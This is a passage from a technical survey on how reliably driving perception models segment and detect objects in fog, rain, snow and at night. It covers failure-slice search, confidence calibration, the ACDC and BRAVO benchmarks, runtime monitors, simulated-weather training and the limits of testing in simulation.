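The method still depends on a vocabulary of concepts that people or another model must supply for training. The experiments include no driving data, and ordinary segmentation models have no layer of named concepts to examine.

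People also have trouble naming clusters. Johnson and colleagues showed 15 participants 40 slices from Domino and a similar tool, asked them where an object detector did badly, and checked each answer on new images. Participants were right more often with these slices than with a random selection of errors, but different people often described the same slice differently. A description that fitted more of a slice's images was not significantly more likely to be correct. For example, every image in a slice may show snow even though the model performs well on most other snowy images.

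### Searching for failures with simulated rain

Another way to find failures is to simulate bad weather. In *How Do We Fail?*, Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022) added simulated rain to lidar data from 123 scenes recorded in clear weather. Their algorithm searched each scene for sequences of disturbances that made the software fail, favouring the most probable ones. The software counted as failing if it lost track of another vehicle or misplaced it by more than two metres.

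In 51% of the scenes with rain of 20 to 40 mm per hour, the search found at least one sequence that made the software fail, compared with 25% for random attempts. At 5 to 15 mm per hour, the figures were 32% and 22%. These percentages count scenes with at least one failure, so they do not mean that the software fails half the time in heavy rain.

In a separate test of how well the software predicts other vehicles' movements, simulated rain caused it to predict that a car driving straight ahead would turn into the test vehicle's lane. A self-driving car might have braked hard for no reason. Such examples are useful for debugging, but they are only as realistic as the simulated rain, and each is a single event, so an engineer still has to work out which conditions they have in common.

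### When a slice has the wrong name

Suppose a team tests a model on 2,000 pedestrians, and the team's tags include dusk but not wet roads. The table shows how many pedestrians the model misses.

| | Wet road | Dry road |
|---|---|---|
| Dusk | 90 of 300 | 5 of 100 |
| Day | 30 of 100 | 75 of 1,500 |

The model misses 30% of pedestrians on wet roads and 5% on dry roads, whatever the time of day. But most of the dusk recordings happen to come from rainy evenings. The search therefore reports dusk as a weak slice, with a miss rate of 24% compared with 10% overall, and the team decides not to drive at dusk. This looks like a success on the test data, because the miss rate for the remaining images is only 6.6%.

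Suppose the cars would encounter 10,000 pedestrians, 10% of them at dusk and 20% on wet roads, with wet roads equally common at all hours. Without any restriction, the model would miss 1,000 of them, or 10%. With a ban on driving at dusk, the cars would encounter 9,000 and the model would miss 900, which is still 10%. A ban on driving on wet roads would rule out twice as much driving, but the model would miss only 400 of 8,000 pedestrians, or 5%.

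If the data had included a tag for wet roads, SliceLine would have ranked wet roads first, with a score of 1.70 against 1.11 for dusk. A team can also test a suspected cause by comparing cases that are otherwise similar. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) did this in the driving simulator CARLA for *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*. Their segmentation model did badly on two of the simulator's pedestrian figures, numbers 9 and 23, where its IoU was 0.16 to 0.20 lower than on the four best figures. The researchers paired pedestrians of similar distance, visibility, size and position in the image, and compared the scores within each pair.

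The gap nearly vanished for figure 9, to between −0.03 and 0.05. That figure had appeared in more difficult situations, so extra training images of it would probably not have helped much. The gap grew to between 0.22 and 0.24 for figure 23, which suggests that the model had trouble with the figure itself.

The same comparison would have shown that dusk was not causing the failures in the example above, but only if someone had recorded whether the road was wet. A simulator stores the details of every scene automatically, whereas a team using real recordings has to decide in advance what to note.

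### Too few images, or none

*Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) starts with a list of risky conditions for pedestrian detection, proposed by a language model and shortened by manual review. The list includes night and glare, but only two of the study's 1,000 images were dark and only three had glare. Hüger then used risk weights to choose 200 images for closer inspection, including both dark images but none with glare. Glare had a low weight partly because it was rare in the data, which makes it even less likely that anyone will examine it.

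The small detector in the test missed a pedestrian in a listed condition in 98.5% of the selected images, compared with 34.0% of images in a random sample. But only 366 of the 1,000 images showed any listed condition, so the share in a random sample could hardly have been much higher. The detector also missed about 95% of the pedestrians in that sample, which makes failures easy to find.

Results from small slices can hide a real weakness or show a false one. If a model detects all 20 pedestrians in a fog slice, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). If a team checks 162 slices and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, it should expect about eight false alarms even if the model has no weak slices. Testing each suspected slice on new images would expose most of these.

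Hüger recommends publishing the measured result together with a list of the slices that have too little data. This is particularly important for weather that is missing from the data. If no image shows hail, SliceLine cannot find a weakness in hail, and clustering has no hail errors to group. Simulation can fill some gaps, but only for weather that someone thought to simulate. In the terms of ISO 21448, a safety standard for driving functions, weather missing from the data may remain an unknown hazard however thoroughly a team searches its existing images.

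## Whether a model's confidence falls when its accuracy does

Before launch, a team can find a model's weak slices by checking its predictions against correct labels. A car on the road has no such labels, so it can only slow down, stop or call for a person if something else signals that its perception is failing. The easiest signal to get is the model's own confidence, because a segmentation network already computes it for every pixel.

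### What a confidence score means

A function called softmax turns a pixel's class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If the scores are 9 for road, 4 for building and 3 for person, and all others are negligible, the model labels the pixel as road with 99% confidence.

A model is calibrated if these numbers can be taken literally, so that 80% of the pixels labelled with 80% confidence are correct. To measure how far a model is from this, researchers sort pixels into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

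ECE = sum over bins of (pixels in bin / all pixels) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model labels 1,000 pixels in clear weather and 1,000 in fog, with the same confidence scores each time.

| | Correct at 95% confidence | Correct at 60% confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 760 of 800 | 120 of 200 | 88% | 0 |
| Fog | 560 of 800 | 90 of 200 | 65% | 0.23 |

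In fog, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.23. Another model might also get only 650 of the 1,000 pixels right in fog, but give 400 pixels a confidence of 95% (380 correct) and the other 600 a confidence of 45% (270 correct). Its ECE would be zero, and a planner could use its confidence to identify the labels more likely to be wrong.

A model that classified 65% of pixels in fog correctly and gave every pixel a confidence of 65% would be perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its scores would be useless for finding the errors. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct pixel has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores would give an AUROC of about 50%.

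### Why a network can be confidently wrong in fog

Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores. If fog lowered the three scores above to 6, 1 and 0, the confidence would still be 99%, even though the evidence for every class would be weaker. Softmax also divides the full 100% among the classes on the model's list, which doesn't include "too foggy to tell".

Training doesn't correct this. It rewards high confidence in the right label on clear images, and a smooth grey patch of fog may resemble a wall or a road from those images. In *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy* (2025), two models trained on clear Cityscapes images both labelled one side of an artificially fogged street as building. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026), a study of surgical images, describes the same mechanism for degraded camera input in general. The degraded image differs from the training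 data, but the model still scores one class far above the others, so measured uncertainty stays low while segmentation accuracy collapses.

### ACDC's test of unreadable regions

ACDC's two annotation passes let researchers test whether a model's confidence is low where it should be. Sakaridis and colleagues made a mask of every pixel whose label changed between the passes. The mask shows which regions people could not reliably identify from the bad-weather image alone.

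In the uncertainty-aware task, a model outputs a label and a confidence for each pixel. The evaluation sets a threshold and treats every pixel with a lower confidence as marked unreadable. Marking a pixel unreadable raises the model's score if the pixel is in the mask and lowers it otherwise. The final score, the average uncertainty-aware IoU (AUIoU), is the mean of the scores at thresholds from 0 to 1. It equals the ordinary mIoU for a model that is 100% confident everywhere.

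The table shows the AUIoU of DeepLabv3+ with three sources of confidence. The network was trained separately on each condition, except in the last column, where it was trained on all of them.

| Source of confidence | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% everywhere | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| Softmax | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| The true mask | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 73.3 |

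Softmax confidence did slightly worse than no confidence estimate, and Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that it is a poor proxy for confidence. But under this score, a readable, correctly labelled pixel with a confidence of 80% counts against the model at every threshold above 0.8, so even a well-calibrated model can score lower than one that always reports full confidence. The gain from using the true mask is more informative. It is largest at night, at about eight points, so a model would benefit most there from identifying unreadable pixels.

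### The BRAVO challenge

The BRAVO challenge of 2024, which attracted nearly 100 submissions, is the largest public comparison of confidence in segmentation models so far. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes two tracks. Teams could train only on Cityscapes in the first track, but could combine up to seven driving datasets, two of them synthetic, in the second.

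The organisers tested every model on six sets of images. One was ACDC, and another consisted of real photographs of objects rarely seen on roads. The other four were altered Cityscapes images, with artificial raindrops on the lens, lens flare, inserted objects, or random backgrounds in place of the road and sidewalk.

Each model received two scores. Semantic reliability combined the mIoU with five measures of confidence, including the ECE and the AUROC. Out-of-distribution (OOD) reliability measured whether confidence dropped on objects outside the 19 training classes. A model has to give a sofa on the road one of those 19 labels, and a planner can discount that label only if the model's confidence is low. The BRAVO index was the harmonic mean of the two scores, which stays low if either is low.

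| Entry | Training data | Semantic | OOD | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-OOD | Cityscapes | 69.8 | 88.1 | 77.9 |
| PixOOD | Cityscapes | 58.7 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| Ensemble | Cityscapes | 64.3 | 58.2 | 61.1 |
| PhyFea | Cityscapes | 66.3 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| SegFormer-B5 (baseline) | Cityscapes | 45.3 | 49.2 | 47.1 |
| InternImage-OOD | Several | 69.3 | 57.1 | 62.6 |
| PixOOD | Several | 52.3 | 72.7 | 60.8 |
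| Ensemble | Several | 64.5 | 54.0 | 58.8 |

The two kinds of reliability were uncorrelated across submissions (R = −0.05), so a team cannot infer one from the other. Training on more datasets did not help either, even for the two methods that entered both tracks.

Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024) describe the winning design in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*. They started with DINOv2, the pre-trained model that also did best in Singapore's violent rain. They added a single linear layer to convert its features into class scores, then trained the whole network on Cityscapes. To isolate the effect of pre-training, they also trained a network of the same type and size as their smallest DINOv2 version, but pre-trained on a much smaller collection of images. This network scored 54.1 on the index, while the smallest DINOv2 version scored 69.9.

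The weaker network had an average mIoU of only 44.9, but its ECE was 1.7%, lower than the winner's 2.0%. On average, its confidence did fall when its accuracy did. The ensemble's AUROC of 92.5% was among the best, so it ranked its labels well, but its ECE was 52.7%, so its confidence was far from its actual accuracy.

Even the winning model's confidence would be a weak safeguard. A planner that set its confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the pixels the model got right would also accept 39% of those the model got wrong.

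### Why a later study found no such advantage

In *U-SEG*, Smith and Ferrie (2026), who had also entered the ensembles in BRAVO, compared DINOv2 with two more conventional backbones (the part of a network that extracts features). They tested calibration and how well the models detected badly segmented images and unfamiliar objects. No backbone was consistently best, and DINOv2 tended to trail on unfamiliar objects. When they tested models on a dataset other than the one used in training, performance collapsed for all three.

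The most likely reason for the difference is the decoder. Smith and Ferrie used Mask2Former throughout, which proposes whole regions and then classifies them. When Kerssies and colleagues replaced the linear layer on their largest DINOv2 model with Mask2Former, the mIoU rose slightly, from 77.6 to 78.2, but the semantic score fell from 70.0 to 49.7 because the confidence scores were much worse.

Smith and Ferrie also had trouble training DINOv2. It reached an mIoU of 75.2 on Cityscapes, against 77.4 for ResNet50, a much older backbone. They blame the lack of variety in their driving datasets. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because the BRAVO winners trained on Cityscapes alone, though they used a version of Mask2Former adapted to this type of backbone.

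The tests also differed. *U-SEG* does not report results for bad weather separately, and the shift it tests is between real streets and a simulated driving dataset. It scores whole images for two of its three tasks, whereas BRAVO scores pixels. BRAVO is therefore better evidence about fog and rain. However, its result applies to a complete network, so a team that changes the decoder would have to measure the confidence again.

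Averaging several predictions is a common way to improve confidence scores, but it is not dependable. In *U-SEG* it brought large gains in some settings and made results worse in others. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) found that under fog, blur and other artificial corruptions, ensembles improved the segmentation but did not reliably fix its calibration.

### Recent measurements in bad weather

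*Semantic Prism* (2026) reports that models trained on clear days had an mIoU of about 46 to 50 and an ECE of 8.5% to 12% on ACDC's validation images. The paper's method for estimating errors raised the AUROC from 89% to 91%, but some confident errors still received a low risk score.

*Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation* found that calibration got worse as artificial fog thickened, though less than accuracy did. Calibration stayed fairly stable in artificial rain.

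Results for object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, seem more reassuring at first sight. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear days and tested them on ACDC. Three were YOLO models, a fast and widely used design, and their ECE stayed below 2.2% in all conditions. The ECE of the other two was already 20% and 44% in clear weather, and rose to as much as 28% and 58% in bad weather.

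A detector's expected calibration error (ECE) covers only the boxes it draws. YOLO11m's ECE improved from 2.1% in clear weather to 1.4% at night, while the share of pedestrians it found fell from 55% to 36%. Its confidence scores at night were accurate for the boxes it drew, but it drew no box, and so gave no score, for most pedestrians. A segmentation model labels every pixel, but a distant pedestrian covers so few pixels that a confident mistake there barely changes the ECE.

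Discarding doubtful output helps less than one might expect, even in good weather. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Prediction to Component Selection in Semantic Segmentation*, divided predictions into connected regions of one class, and counted a region as failed if it overlapped no true region of that class. In one Cityscapes test, they rejected the 10% of regions in each image that seemed most likely to have failed. About 24% of the remaining regions had still failed. (Many of these may be tiny specks, which count as much as a whole car.)

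### Checking the image instead of the model

Another option is to ignore the model's confidence and check whether the image looks unlike the training data. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) did this with features from large pre-trained models. With CLIP's features, the AUROC for telling ACDC's fog images from normal ones was between 94% and nearly 100%. Such a monitor can work even when the segmentation model is wrong with high confidence, because it doesn't depend on that model's output.

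Detecting unusual images is not the same as detecting errors, because a model can be right about an unusual image. ACDC's fog is also intense by design. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) describes a camera-health monitor that was trained on artificial damage and recognised real fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84%. Tesla's driver assistance also includes degradation detection. *Beyond Uncertainty* combines confidence, image quality, the shape of the predicted regions and their consistency over time into a single risk score.

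### Where to set the threshold

Someone has to decide how strong any signal must be before the car reacts. Suppose a monitor checks a car's perception once a minute, and perception fails dangerously in 100 of 10,000 minutes of mixed driving. The team considers one missed failure as bad as 100 needless stops.

| Sensitivity | Failures caught | Failures missed | Needless stops | Cost, in needless stops |
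|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 40 | 99 | 4,099 |
| Medium | 80 | 20 | 495 | 2,495 |
| High | 95 | 5 | 2,970 | 3,470 |

The medium setting gives the best balance between failures and needless stops. Going from medium to high would prevent 15 more failures but cause 2,475 more needless stops, or 165 for each failure prevented.

Now suppose the car spends 10,000 minutes in fog, where perception fails in 2,000 of them, and the monitor catches the same proportions as before. The medium setting misses 400 failures and causes 400 needless stops, for a total penalty of 40,400. The high setting misses 100 failures and causes 2,400 needless stops, for a total penalty of 12,400. So the same team should choose a more sensitive setting in fog, even though its priorities haven't changed. If the network's confidence stays high when it is wrong in fog, a monitor based on that confidence will catch fewer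 failures than in this example.

If the monitor gave a calibrated probability of failure p, the car could use the same stopping rule in all weather. Stopping is needless with probability 1 − p, and driving on misses a failure with probability p. If a missed failure is as bad as λ needless stops, the car should stop whenever p is at least 1/(1 + λ), which is about 1% for λ = 100. Calibration errors of around 10 percentage points, like those measured per pixel on ACDC, would make such a low threshold meaningless.

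*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) applies the same rule to the boxes of an object detector, where λ is the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one missed object. With λ fixed, using a separate threshold for each kind of weather changed the total cost by no more than 3%, presumably because the detector's scores already fall in bad weather. The calibration was still imperfect. In real fog, 17% of the boxes with a stated probability of about 9% contained an object, so these estimates were too low.

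Limiting the share of missed objects instead can cause many false alarms. Taylor and colleagues set the limit at 20%. A threshold chosen on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, and lowering it enough to meet the limit produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, so many that a car braking for each one could not drive. Even at its lowest threshold, the detector missed 11% to 18% of the objects.

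## Training on simulated weather

A team may prefer to improve the perception itself, because lowering a detector's threshold cannot recover a pedestrian that the detector never registers. The most direct way is to train on labelled photographs of bad weather, but someone has to wait for the weather and then spend hours labelling each image. Simulated weather augmentation avoids the wait and the extra labelling by adding artificial fog, rain, snow or darkness to clear images that people have already labelled.

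### Fog from an equation

Four years before they published ACDC, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added fog to Cityscapes and called the result Foggy Cityscapes. They used the standard optical model for daytime fog, which mixes the colour of each object with the colour of the fog:

observed colour = t × clear colour + (1 − t) × fog colour, with t = exp(−βd)

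Here d is the distance from the camera in metres, β is the density of the fog, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Visibility is the distance at which t has dropped to 0.05, which equals 2.996/β.

With β = 0.02 per metre, visibility is about 150 metres, and t is 0.37 at 50 metres and 0.14 at 100 metres. Suppose a pedestrian's coat has a brightness of 40 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the wall right behind it has a brightness of 90. The difference of 50 levels shrinks to 18 at 50 metres and to 7 at 100 metres.

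Since fog doesn't move anything, the original labels still fit the new image. But the equation needs a distance for every pixel, and the distances in Cityscapes, which are calculated by comparing images from two cameras, contain large holes and errors. If a hole covers a pedestrian 20 metres away, the software may fill it with the distance of a building 100 metres away. It then uses a t of 0.14 instead of 0.67, and the pedestrian almost disappears but is still labelled "person". If the software instead gives the background near the pedestrian the pedestrian's distance, it leaves a clear halo that real fog wouldn't produce, and a model could learn to find people by this halo.

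Sakaridis and colleagues repaired the distances by dividing each image into about 2,000 patches of similar colour and treating each patch as a flat surface. Where a patch had too few reliable distances, they used the surface of a nearby patch of similar colour. They also found that sunny scenes made poor fog images because sharp shadows remained visible. For their main training set they kept only overcast scenes in which the software had taken the fog colour from the sky, which left 550 of 3,475 images.

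They tested the result on Foggy Driving, a set of 101 real photographs that they took with a phone around Zurich or found on the web. A network trained on clear Cityscapes images had an mIoU of 34.9. Further training on the foggy images raised it to 37.8, or to 36.2 if the software filled the holes with the nearest known distance. The training settings mattered at least as much as the distances. When they kept the training steps the same size instead of gradually reducing them, the score fell to 34.4 even with the repaired distances.

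A newer network, RefineNet, improved from 44.3 to 46.3. It reached 49.7 when the researchers added 20,000 more foggy images. They ran a clear-weather model on the original images and used its predictions, rather than human labels, to label the foggy versions.

In a separate test with an object detector, average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false alarms, rose from 30.5 to 35.3 for cars but stayed at 10.3 for pedestrians. The test used only 33 photographs.

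A later test on more images did not show the earlier improvement. On ACDC's fog images, Sakaridis and colleagues measured an mIoU of 45.6 for a RefineNet trained on Foggy Cityscapes, slightly below the 46.4 for one trained only on clear images. A method from *Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2018), which combined simulated fog with unlabelled photographs of real fog, scored 51.2 on the same images.

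### Editing photographs with generative models

The equation assumes daylight and evenly distributed fog. No similar equation exists for night scenes, where the software would have to add lit windows and headlight glow missing from the original photograph. Generative models can do this from a written instruction. *Cityscape-Adverse* (Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues, 2024) used one to make eight versions of every Cityscapes photograph, including rain, fog, snow, night and low sun, with prompts such as "change the season to winter with snow".

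The original labels stay correct only if the model changes nothing but the weather, and it sometimes changed the scene too. In some foggy images, parts of a person turned into mist. Some winter images lacked parts of people's bodies, and in one spring image a bed of flowers replaced the road. Trees also appeared on roofs and in the sky.

The researchers checked all 500 validation images in each version by hand. They rejected 22 foggy images and 34 autumn ones because the labels were wrong or the images looked unrealistic, and they rejected no night images. They did not check the training images. If the foggy training images are faulty at the same rate, about 130 of the 2,975 would be faulty.

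Suryanto and colleagues tested six networks on the edited images and on real bad-weather images from ACDC's validation set, which has about 100 images per condition. The table shows the six networks' average mIoU, calculated from the published scores.

| Training images | Test images | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Edited Cityscapes | 69.0 | 66.3 | 41.8 | 61.7 |
| Clear | Real (ACDC) | 67.3 | 52.8 | 49.1 | 22.6 |
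| Edited | Real (ACDC) | 68.8 | 52.7 | 54.2 | 37.5 |

Training on edited images raised the score by 15 points at night and 5 in snow, but made almost no difference in fog or rain. The clear-weather networks had the most to learn at night, so even imperfect night images helped. After this training, the best network scored only about 44 at night.

The first two rows show how much simulated and real test results can differ. Mask2Former's mIoU was 69.0 on edited night images and 31.4 on real ones. A developer who relied on the edited images would have concluded that snow was the main problem and night was fairly safe, when night was by far the worst condition.

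The networks scored similarly in edited and real fog, but this may be a coincidence. They lost an average of 10 points on Cityscapes when the generative model added fog. On ACDC, they scored higher in real fog than on clear images, where they averaged only 61. Scores on ACDC therefore depend on its streets and camera as well as the weather.

Poor images can also make a network worse. An older method, GenVal, describes a photograph in words, then generates a new picture from that description and the label map. The new pictures often had distorted cars, buildings and lane markings. Networks trained on GenVal's images alone scored 12 to 19 points lower in real bad weather than networks trained on the original photographs.

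Newer methods give more control over the generated weather. *UDA-Restoration* (Bibi and Kamal, 2026) summarises several, including W-ControlUDA, which improved mIoU by 4.3 points in fog and 5.1 points in snow. Its own method instead cleans up a degraded image before segmentation. Sakaridis and colleagues tried this for fog in 2017 with three older methods and found no reliable benefit, partly because removing fog from an image is harder than adding it.

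### Simulated drives

A third approach is to render the whole scene on a computer. The software stores the distance and class of every object, so missing distance data and altered objects can't cause labelling errors. However, the streets, people and weather may all look artificial. In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) rendered 25,000 foggy street scenes and found that training on them gave better results on real fog than earlier methods. Combining them with the earlier training data improved the results further.

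Simulators also let researchers test what happens when someone drives using a network's labels. In *survAIval*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2023) built a two-seat test rig around the driving simulator CARLA. One person steered while seeing only a segmentation network's coloured label map, the speed and the state of the traffic lights. A second person saw the normal view and took over when a situation became dangerous.

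The researchers trained one network on clear weather. They then trained copies of it further on rain, fog or night, and another copy on all three. They tested each network for two hours in each kind of weather, in drives of at most ten minutes, and the drivers did not know which network they were using. The table shows how often the second person had to intervene because of the network's mistakes.

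| Network trained on | Clear | Rain | Fog | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather only | 4 | 5 | 13 | 17 |
| The condition in the test | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rain, fog and night | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

In six hours of bad weather, the clear-weather network caused 35 interventions, or about one every ten minutes. The network trained on all three conditions caused seven, and the three specialised networks together caused one. The clear-weather network had a pedestrian IoU of 0.02 in fog and 0.06 at night, compared with 0.49 in clear weather. The specialised fog network scored only 0.30 in fog, yet it caused no interventions in two hours. A human driver can probably make sense of a patchy or flickering label map that would confuse planning software.

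Within the simulator, the difference between clear-weather and bad-weather training is large enough to be convincing. The advantage of specialised networks is less certain. If they were no better than the network trained on everything, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would still occur about 7% of the time. Kowol and colleagues also advise caution because there were so few interventions. On ACDC, HRNet did better in fog, night, rain and snow when trained on all four conditions than when trained only on the condition being tested. In fog, the scores were 74.7 and 70.8. Specialised networks also require the car to recognise the weather and choose the right network. The fog network's mIoU on clear images was only 0.13.

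Kowol and colleagues had earlier used the same rig to collect training data. They saved the last three seconds before each of 50 interventions involving pedestrians, and replaced part of a network's training images with these scenes. The average distance between interventions rose from 7.7 to 13.8 km. Adding the same amount of ordinary pedestrian images did not increase the distance, which averaged 7.5 km. Each average is based on only 11 to 21 interventions, but the results suggest that which scenes a simulator produces matters more than how many.

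### Waymo's world model

Robotaxi companies use simulation on a much larger scale. Waymo (2026) reports that its software has driven billions of miles in simulation and nearly 200 million miles on public roads without a human driver. In February 2026, the company introduced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and lidar data for an entire drive. One demonstration of the model begins with a real encounter with a wrong-way car and continues with generated images.

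According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo's world model builds on Genie 3, a general model that creates interactive 3D worlds, which Waymo trained further to produce lidar data. Genie 3 now has a successor, Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*. Waymo's older recordings contain few or no examples of some dangerous conditions, but the new model can generate tornadoes and flooded streets. Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026) also mentions simulated snow on the Golden Gate Bridge.

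With a generative model, the car can react and the scene changes in response, which an equation or an edited photograph can't offer. But unlike a rendering engine, a generative model does not automatically keep a list of the objects it has drawn, so the labels have to come from the description it was given, from another model or from people. If the description includes a pedestrian and the generated images don't, a label taken from the description is wrong in the same way as in an edited photograph.

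Generated lidar data for very rare weather is also hard to check. A person can judge whether a picture of a snowstorm looks plausible, but few people could judge the laser reflections from it. Only recordings from a similar storm could show whether the generated reflections are accurate.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company prepares for winter by combining real driving, closed test tracks and simulation. By then, its cars had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions in places such as Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. On test tracks, the company deliberately creates extreme situations, such as a loss of grip on ice. It uses simulation to practise all year round and to cover events such as the snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025, which it calls once-in-100-years.

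### Learning from unlabelled bad weather

Domain adaptation is a compromise between simulating bad weather and labelling real images of it. The model trains on labelled clear-weather images and unlabelled images of real bad weather. A team still has to drive in bad weather to collect images, but doesn't have to label them.

When Sakaridis and colleagues tested eight such methods on ACDC in 2021, six did worse than no adaptation. The table compares three of these methods with the same network, both without adaptation and when trained on real labels.

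| Training | mIoU | IoU for person | IoU for sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear images only | 38.0 | 43.1 | 44.2 |
| Adaptation with ADVENT | 32.7 | 32.6 | 18.3 |
| Adaptation with MRNet | 36.1 | 47.8 | 5.0 |
| Adaptation with FDA | 45.7 | 47.0 | 54.7 |
| 100 ACDC labels | 47.1 | 42.5 | 87.7 |
| 1,600 ACDC labels | 55.3 | 51.1 | 92.5 |

Several of the older methods, including ADVENT, train a second network to classify whether an output belongs to a clear or a bad-weather image, and reward the segmentation network for outputs that the second network misclassifies. This makes the outputs for the two kinds of image more alike, but not necessarily more accurate. FDA instead gives the clear training images the overall colour and brightness of the bad-weather ones, so it is a simple form of weather simulation.

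MRNet segmented people better than the unadapted network did, although its mIoU was lower. Its poor result for the sky accounts for the whole drop. Using 100 labelled real images greatly improved segmentation of the sky but did not improve segmentation of people, perhaps because 100 images contain few pedestrians. A team that cared mainly about pedestrians might have preferred MRNet or FDA to the 100 labelled images.

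Adaptation has improved much since then. Leta and colleagues list ACDC scores of 68.0 for HRDA, 70.4 for MIC, 72.6 for CoDA and 73.8 for WA²Net. The best of these is close to the 75.0 that HRNet reached with all of ACDC's labels. The IoU for people is also close, at 72.8 for WA²Net and 75.5 for HRNet. Part of the progress comes from better networks, since the newer methods' models have about twice as many parameters as the one tested in 2021. Rein and SoRA, the two methods that slightly adjust a large pre-trained model, score higher still without ACDC's labels.

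Real labels are therefore no longer essential for training a network to score well on ACDC, but they are still essential for measuring the score. All the results in this comparison depend on the 2,000 test images that people labelled by hand. Without them, nobody would have noticed that six of the eight older methods had made the network worse.

### Simulation for training and simulation for testing

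Waymo uses its world model for both training and validation. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that the generated worlds help train the driving software on rare situations, while Digital Today reports that Waymo considers the model a key part of how it validates safety. These two uses place very different demands on a simulator.

Simulated training images do not have to be realistic to be useful. Testing the trained network on real photographs shows whether the simulated images helped, as it did for GenVal. A simulated test has no such check, and every flaw in the simulator directly affects the result.

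A pass in simulation is harder to interpret than a failure. A failure gives engineers a specific problem to investigate and try to reproduce on a test track. Machiraju and Balasubramanian (2020), in *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, trained a generative model to add fog that would mislead a steering network. The fog changed the predicted steering angle by nearly 1 radian on average, or almost 60 degrees. That is a good reason to examine the network, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary fog would cause such an error, because the researchers designed the images to produce it. When the software passes, the simulation may have lacked the features of real weather that would make it fail.

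Tests in simulated weather are most misleading when the same simulator also produced the training images. Leta and colleagues trained a small network, a version of BiSeNetV2 with an additional reconstruction branch, on Foggy Cityscapes. Its mIoU was 74.2 in dense simulated fog, only 2.5 points lower than in clear weather. On two collections of real fog, Foggy Zurich and Foggy Driving, it scored 53.5 and 50.4 without having trained on any real fog.

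These results were better than those of the older methods in the comparison, so the simulated fog was probably useful. But the first result alone would have made fog look like an almost solved problem. Some of the difference between the two results is due to unfamiliar streets and cameras. The comparison on real fog also leaves out BiSeNetV2 without the additional branch, so it doesn't show how much the branch helped there.

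The difference may be partly because simulated fog is easier to see through than real fog. The additional branch raised the network's average score over three fog densities from 58.0 to 75.4, but half of that gain disappeared when the researchers left out the reconstruction task. The network had evidently benefited from learning to undo the fog equation, which is easier than removing real fog.

Every photograph contains some random noise from the camera's sensor. Suppose the noise is about 3 brightness levels in the earlier example, where fog reduced the difference between a coat and a wall from 50 levels to 7. The equation multiplies everything in the clear photograph by t, so it also reduces the noise from 3 levels to 0.4. The coat therefore stands out from the noise as clearly as before, apart from small rounding errors. Real fog reduces the contrast before the light reaches the sensor,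 which then adds its full 3 levels of noise to a difference of only 7. Real fog also drifts in patches, wets the lens and scatters headlight beams, and Foggy Cityscapes includes none of these effects.

A more convincing experiment would score the same networks on simulated and real fog, before and after training on the simulation. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) already recommends part of this test, judging a fog simulator by whether training on its images improves a clear-weather model on real fog. A control network should receive the same amount of extra training on clear images, since more training may help by itself. The results on ACDC also show why one small collection of real photographs isn't enough.

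ACDC would allow an even closer comparison because it pairs each foggy photograph with a clear one of the same place. Researchers could estimate the visibility in the foggy photograph, add simulated fog of that density to the clear one, and compare a network's errors on the two images. This would work for roads, buildings and signs, but not for people and cars, which will have moved. If the network stopped detecting traffic signs at 60 metres in real fog and at 90 metres in simulated fog, tests on the simulation would overestimate its range by 30 metres.

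A simulator that gives the wrong scores may still rank networks correctly. In the *Cityscape-Adverse* experiment, edited night images made all six networks look far better than they were, but the same two networks scored highest on both edited and real images, and the same two scored lowest. Such a test can help a team choose between networks, but it cannot measure how many pedestrians the chosen network will miss at night, which the team must know before letting a car drive in the dark.

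## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

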